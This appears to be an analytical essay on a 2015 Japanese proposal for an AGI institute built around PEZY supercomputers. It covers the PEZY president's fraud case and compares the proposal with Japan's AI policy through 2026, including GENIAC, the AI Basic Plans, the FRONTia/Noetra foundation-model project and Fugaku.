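Saito's early machines took second place in 2014 and the first three places in 2015 on the Green500, a list that ranks supercomputers by performance per watt. In November 2017, machines with his newest processor again took the top three places. Another, Gyoukou, reached 19.4 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflops) and became the fourth-fastest computer in the world, according to *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud* (Feldman, 2017).

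Prosecutors arrested Saito and a colleague, Daisuke Suzuki, on 5 December 2017. They suspected the two of padding expenses to obtain 431 million yen in subsidies from NEDO, a government body that funds energy and industrial technology, according to The Japan Times' *Chief of firm behind world's fourth-fastest supercomputer arrested in Tokyo for alleged fraud* (2017). The following April, the marine research agency that housed Gyoukou ended its contract with ExaScaler, Saito's cooling company. ExaScaler had to remove the machine, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Japan cancels contract, kicks out 4th fastest supercomputer amid fraud charges*.

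In July 2018 the Tokyo District Court gave Suzuki a suspended three-year prison sentence for fraud. By then the sum had grown to about 653 million yen, according to The Japan Times' *Ex-exec of Japanese supercomputer venture gets suspended prison term* (2018). The judge found that Suzuki had not played the leading role and that Saito had given the instructions to pad the costs. That finding was not a verdict on Saito, who was still on trial.

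Saito would probably have missed his exascale date even without the arrest. Gyoukou had reached a fifth of the 100 petaflops he had called technically possible for 2017, and an exascale machine in 2018 would have had to be 50 times as fast as Gyoukou. The first computer to pass one exaflops in the official TOP500 ranking was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in May 2022. Two Chinese exascale machines were reported in 2021, but China did not enter them in the ranking. Frontier performed 52 billion operations a second per watt, so Saito's target of 60 billion for 2020 was ambitious but plausible. Matsuda's budget was less realistic, since Frontier cost about $600 million, roughly three times the 25 billion yen he had allowed.

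Nobody has built the brain-scale processor. Intel's Hala Point, a brain-like computer from 2024 about the size of a microwave oven, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, around one ninetieth of Saito's number. PEZY survived the scandal and still makes many-core processors. It announced a system for analysing human genomes in 2024 and support for PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, in 2025. Its PEZY-SC4s chip, shown at a conference in August 2025, has 2,048 cores, an eighth of the number on the 2017 roadmap.

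### Did language models prove him right?

The AI systems that have since come closest to AGI are large language models, which draw little on theories of the cortex. They learn mainly by predicting the next word or word fragment in huge amounts of text. Most use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The models improved greatly as companies trained them with more computing power, which supports Matsuda and Saito's emphasis on hardware.

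For a while, an exascale computer was about the right size for training a leading language model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI needed about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which would take one exascale machine eight months at full speed. For Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10^26 operations. The same machine would need 16 years for that, longer than the planned life of Matsuda's institute. Language models also need a different type of computer. Scientific supercomputers calculate with many digits, but language models need only a few and mostly require fast multiplication of large tables of numbers. Saito had anticipated this, since he founded a company for such AI hardware in 2016.

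The transformer is also the best test so far of the idea that a few people can find a general learning method. Eight people developed it, fewer than in Matsuda's smallest institute. But they worked for Google, one of the richest companies in the world, and their discovery did not give it a monopoly. Google published the method, OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and the advantage went to companies that could afford to train very large models. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most encouraging case for Matsuda, because it put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at only $5.6 million. His budget could have covered that, but the figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the computers.

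The cortex-based route has produced nothing comparable to a language model, but in 2017 it was still a respectable choice. Chuma and colleagues expected brain-imitating AI to eventually become the core of the field. Their main argument was that it would use less energy, and that argument is still a good one. They estimated that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, used 250 kilowatts, as much as 12,000 human brains. Brain-like designs may yet make AI cheaper to run, but an institute that had committed itself to HTM in 2015 would have spent its first decade on the wrong method.

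HTM and language models both learn by prediction and apply one general procedure to many kinds of data. Matsuda was therefore partly right about the master algorithm, though it did not need to resemble the cortex.

### Individuals or giant projects?

In August 2015, two months before Matsuda's keynote, the Japanese policy institute NIRA published interviews with several experts on the future of AI. One of them, Masakazu Kobayashi of KDDI Research Institute, a telecommunications research company, criticised how Japan was trying to catch up. He said its universities and companies had missed the rise of deep learning after 2006 and were now hurriedly founding AI institutes. He warned that taxpayers' money would be wasted if these were only for show. He argued that Japan should first help individual researchers develop a broad outlook and sound judgement, and only then pay for expensive institutes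 and giant projects.

This criticism applies only in part to Matsuda's institute, which is tiny and whose own budget is for people. But if the exascale computer is included, it accounts for 65% to 85% of the cost, so most of the money would go on one large piece of equipment. Matsuda also planned to select people who were already gifted and have them all work toward one goal, rather than give many researchers the freedom to choose their own.

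Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, offered another alternative in the same publication. He thought Japan could still win because its AI society had about 3,000 members, against about 5,000 in the international one, and because language was no handicap in work on algorithms. He expected Japan to catch up in about two years if it trained a new generation of engineers to apply deep learning. He chose the right method, though he was much too optimistic about the time it would take.

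In 2015 nobody could be sure which method would work. If Japan had followed Kobayashi's advice and spread Matsuda's 13.5 billion yen among researchers with different ideas, some of them would almost certainly have chosen deep learning, an advantage Kobayashi did not mention.

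## How does Japan's AI policy compare with what he asked for?

Japan's government now spends far more on AI than Matsuda asked for, but for a different purpose. He wanted a few dozen gifted people to build a superintelligence on a Japanese computer. In 2026 the government is paying a consortium of large companies to build an AI model for robots, mostly on American chips, and it wants everyone else to use AI.

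### The groups he praised in 2015

According to Dentsu-ho, Matsuda named three efforts besides Saito's company that might still reverse Japan's disadvantage when he spoke at the WIRED event in September 2015: Yamakawa's Whole Brain Architecture group, the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango, and a new AI centre at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST).

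The three organisations he counted largely involved the same few people. Yamakawa, Ichisugi of AIST and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo had founded the group in 2013. Dwango's chairman came to its third meeting and then set up the laboratory, as Yamakawa told Ono in *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?* (2015). Yamakawa became the laboratory's director, and he and Matsuo were also visiting researchers at the AIST centre.

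Dwango closed its laboratory in 2019. The Whole Brain Architecture group became a nonprofit in 2015 and has kept working on brain-like designs but has not produced an AGI. AIST pursued several kinds of AI from the beginning. Slides on its centre published by RIETI, an economic research institute, list models of the hippocampus and other brain regions alongside AI for industrial robots, cars, shops and health care. AIST now jointly leads the government's largest AI project, which is about robots.

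### Aim: using AI rather than reaching AGI

Japan's current AI policy dates from the years after ChatGPT's release. In February 2024 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and NEDO, the funding body in Saito's subsidy case, started GENIAC, a programme that provides computing power to organisations developing foundation models (large general models that others can adapt). According to METI, the fourth round supports 16 projects, so the programme, unlike Matsuda's proposed institute, doesn't depend on one team choosing the right method.

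The AI Act followed in 2025. It is a framework law that requires the government to draw up a basic plan for AI. The cabinet adopted the first plan that December and the second on 14 July 2026. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office says the first plan was meant to help with population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. As the government describes them, none of these measures makes AGI or superintelligence a national goal. Neither term appears in the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026), which covers every part of the new plan.

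The government shares Matsuda's premise that AI will decide how countries rank. According to Dentsu-ho, Saito told the WIRED audience in 2015 that a country's power would come to equal the performance of its AGI. In the second plan, the government links national strength to how well a society uses AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves. It started with its own staff and is giving 180,000 of them access to generative AI.

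The government emphasises two kinds of AI for industry. "Vertical AI" is built for one field, such as shipbuilding, and learns from the records and unwritten know-how of people who work in it. "Physical AI" controls robots, vehicles and other machines. METI wants about 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040.

The government is planning for modest gains from AI rather than for Inoue's Second Great Divergence. A projection in a footnote to the plan has faster adoption adding 0.2 percentage points to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that does not come from extra labour or capital. In the simple model of an economy run by machines, doubling the machines' quality raised growth by seven percentage points.

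A serious objection to this strategy dates from 2015, when Yamakawa told Ono that companies used to gain an edge by specialising, for example in recognising faces, until deep learning produced systems that recognise objects of every kind. He thought it would become increasingly hard to build strength in one domain at a time. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) concedes that general models may eventually replace specialised ones, and concludes that Japan must move fast. A better answer is that even a very general model would need data from Japanese factories to run them well, and most of that data is not on the internet. This would give the factories' owners bargaining power, though only until the model could learn the work by watching or practising it.

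### What the government means by "AI sovereignty"

Matsuda wanted Japan to own the most powerful AI. The government's goal of "AI sovereignty" is much more modest. The government wants Japan to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and to be able to choose and run AI it trusts whenever it needs to. In defence, public administration and critical infrastructure, the government wants systems that would keep working if a foreign supplier cut Japan off. Elsewhere, it is willing to divide the work with friendly countries.

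The ruling party is blunter. It calls a strategy aimed only at owning a Japanese general-purpose model "strategically insufficient", and it considers it unrealistic for Japan to be self-sufficient at every level, from chips to applications.

The second half of the policy is to make other countries depend on Japan. According to the white paper, Japanese companies have 28% of the world market for chip-making equipment, 53% for silicon wafers and 78% for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. Before cutting off Japan's access to AI, an American government would have to consider what Japan could withhold in return. This is a real deterrent, but withholding supplies would take effect slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working without Japanese photoresist.

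The second plan also includes a mild counterpart to Matsuda's "Yamato spirit". The government promises to promote AI "based on Japan's culture and customs" and to collect more high-quality text in Japanese. The ruling party wants people to be able to compare which values different models prioritize, so they can choose between them. If that works, Japan could avoid a foreign AI's values without inventing a superintelligence.

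### Matsuo's request for AGI

The clearest official request for AGI came in November 2025 from Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy. In a one-page submission to the government's growth council, *成長戦略のコアとしてのAIへの投資について* ("On investment in AI as the core of the growth strategy"), he asked the state to support ambitious development towards AGI. This was one item in a list that also included data centres, start-ups, robots, AI for scientific research and payments to copyright holders. He did not ask for a separate AGI institute or name a sum.

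Matsuo also said that Japan's public investment in AI is less than 1/30 of the American figure, and its private investment less than 1/100. His chart covers only public investment. It shows total government investment from 2019 to 2023 of $10 billion each for Japan and South Korea, $133 billion for China, and $329 billion for the United States.

The American figure, an average of $66 billion a year, is hard to believe because federal agencies were spending a few billion dollars a year on AI research. It looks much more like private investment, which Stanford University's AI Index put at $67 billion for 2023 alone. If the American total includes private money, the public gap is much smaller than thirty to one. The private ratio is more plausible, and it matches the 100:1 that Matsuda gave for the United States and Japan ten years earlier.

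### Money: a hundred times his budget

The largest project is FRONTia, which METI launched in July 2026 to develop a Japanese foundation model that handles images, sound and video as well as text. A new company, Noetra, leads the main part of the work. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, reported 387.3 billion yen in aid for the first year. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reported that the total may reach 1 trillion yen over five years, with later payments tied to progress.

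| Spending | Period | Billion yen a year |
|---|---|---|
| Matsuda's institute and exascale computer | 15 years | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| Education ministry's request | 2015 | 10 |
| Government budget for AI | fiscal 2024 | 164 |
| FRONTia, at most | five years from 2026 | 200 |
| Alphabet's capital spending | 2026 | about 29,000 |

The 2024 figure was 44% higher than the year before. It comes from *生成AIの産業における可能性* ("The potential of generative AI in industry"), slides that Matsuo presented to the government's AI Strategy Council.

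FRONTia's first year costs at least ten times as much as Matsuda's entire 15-year plan. But the problem he complained of remains, because Alphabet will spend the equivalent of FRONTia's five-year budget in less than two weeks. The government admits in the second plan that the gap in private investment between Japan and faster-growing countries had widened by 2025.

### People: engineers on loan

In 2015 Matsuda expected little from bureaucrats and large companies, but FRONTia brings the two together. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda are Noetra's core members, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it, as NEC announced in *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). The participants include steelmakers, insurers, Japan's three largest banks and Rakuten, whose head had warned six months earlier against counterproductive notions of digital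 sovereignty.

Most of the core engineers are on loan from these companies, from AIST and from the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks. This is an advantage for a robot model, since the same companies own the factories that can supply data. But engineers on loan still have careers at their old employers, and a project with 44 investors will find it hard to drop an approach that some of them need. Noetra does have one technical leader, Daisuke Okanohara, co-founder and chief executive of Preferred Networks, who is in charge of developing the model (Preferred Networks, 2026).

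AIST leads a smaller "Exploratory Track" within FRONTia, as GENIAC (2026) reported after a workshop in July. This track is the part of the project closest to Matsuda's search for a new method. In the second plan, the government also promises better pay and living conditions to attract top researchers from Japan and abroad, but much of what it says about talent concerns people who can introduce AI into ordinary workplaces.

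Japan already had a programme for "petit geniuses" when Matsuda proposed his institute. Since 2000, the Information-technology Promotion Agency has used the programme, called Mitou, to pay talented young programmers to carry out their own projects. Matsuo praised it in his 2024 slides. It supports individuals, though, and doesn't gather them around one goal.

The organisation most like Matsuda's institute is Sakana AI, a private company that former Google researchers founded in Tokyo in 2023. One of the founders, Llion Jones, was among the eight people who developed the transformer. By late 2025 investors valued the company at more than $2 billion. It also participates in Noetra.

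### Computers: Fugaku and American chips

Japan came close to building the exascale computer Matsuda wanted, without Saito. Fugaku, which the research institute RIKEN built with Fujitsu, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2020 and remained so until Frontier overtook it in 2022. It reached 442 petaflops on the standard test, 42 times the speed of the K computer, and passed one exaflops on a test using lower-precision arithmetic. It cost about 130 billion yen, roughly five times what Matsuda had budgeted for a machine twice as fast.

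Fugaku did not bring Japan close to AGI. In 2024 a group of universities and companies released Fugaku-LLM, a language model trained on nearly 14,000 of its processors. It had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The group had to rework standard software for Fugaku's processors, because most AI developers write for NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs).

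The second plan includes a successor to Fugaku "suited to the AI era". RIKEN is designing it with Fujitsu and NVIDIA and aims to have it running around 2030. Fujitsu will supply the CPUs, but NVIDIA's GPUs will run most of the AI computation. Saito had wanted to reach the singularity using only Japanese technology.

Noetra depends on NVIDIA even more. It plans a computing centre with about 27,500 of the company's Rubin GPUs, which should open in June 2028. By NVIDIA's figures, each GPU can perform about 17 × 10^15 operations a second in the simple arithmetic that AI training uses. If the centre uses a third of that capacity, it could repeat the training of Grok 4, which will be almost three years old by then, in a little over a month. The centre would be powerful by any standard except that of the leading American companies.

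According to GENIAC (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at FRONTia's launch that Japan "should not outsource its national intellectual capital". Huang was there to sell computers to Japan. Owning the GPUs protects Japan better than renting an American model, but Japan would still need American permission to replace them.

### Where Japanese models stand in late 2026

No Japanese model is among the world's best. The ruling party said in its white paper that by 2027 METI should have a foundation for AI agents that matches the top models on the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In November 2026, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. All three companies are American, and the best models that anyone may download and run are Chinese.

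Japan is unlikely to meet the 2027 target. The Noetra consortium hopes to release its first model by March 2027 and an improved one each year, but its large computing centre won't open until 2028. Noetra may not be trying to meet the target, since Asia Times reported that it does not intend to compete with OpenAI on general-use models. Its roadmap starts with a model that reasons in Japanese, followed by one that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028 and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030.

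The party's longer-term target is for the project's AI to carry out real-world tasks, "including specialized professional work", by 2029. An AI that could do this in most professions would be close to AGI, and 2029 is the date Matsuda took from Kurzweil. The party does not call its target AGI, although it interviewed Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, about the great transformation he expects AI to bring.

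Officials are fairly frank about Japan's position. At the FRONTia launch, Matsuo said the country still had difficulty competing with the most advanced models. NEDO's chairman, Tamotsu Saito (not connected with the engineer's company), said that Japan had fallen behind the United States and China but had made steady progress over two years in computing, skills and data.

### Did Matsuda influence any of this?

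Matsuda had contact with people who make AI policy. METI co-hosted the WIRED event, and one of its officials appeared on a panel there with Matsuo. But similar conclusions do not show that Matsuda influenced policy, because anyone who compared Japanese and American spending in 2015 or 2025 could have concluded that Japan was in danger. Matsuo does not mention Matsuda in his submission or in his 2024 slides.

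The slides suggest a simpler cause, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which begins their timeline of Japanese AI policy. The ruling party formed its AI project team about two months later, and the AI Strategy Council began work in May 2023.

Matsuo's own talk came closest, of those at the 2015 event, to anticipating the present policy. He distinguished "adult AI", which analyses large amounts of data, from "child AI", which learns to see and move. He argued that Google and Amazon were already strong in adult AI, but that child AI suited manufacturing, construction, agriculture and food processing, where Japanese companies had a chance. Eleven years later, at the launch of FRONTia, he called physical AI "truly a battle we cannot afford to lose".
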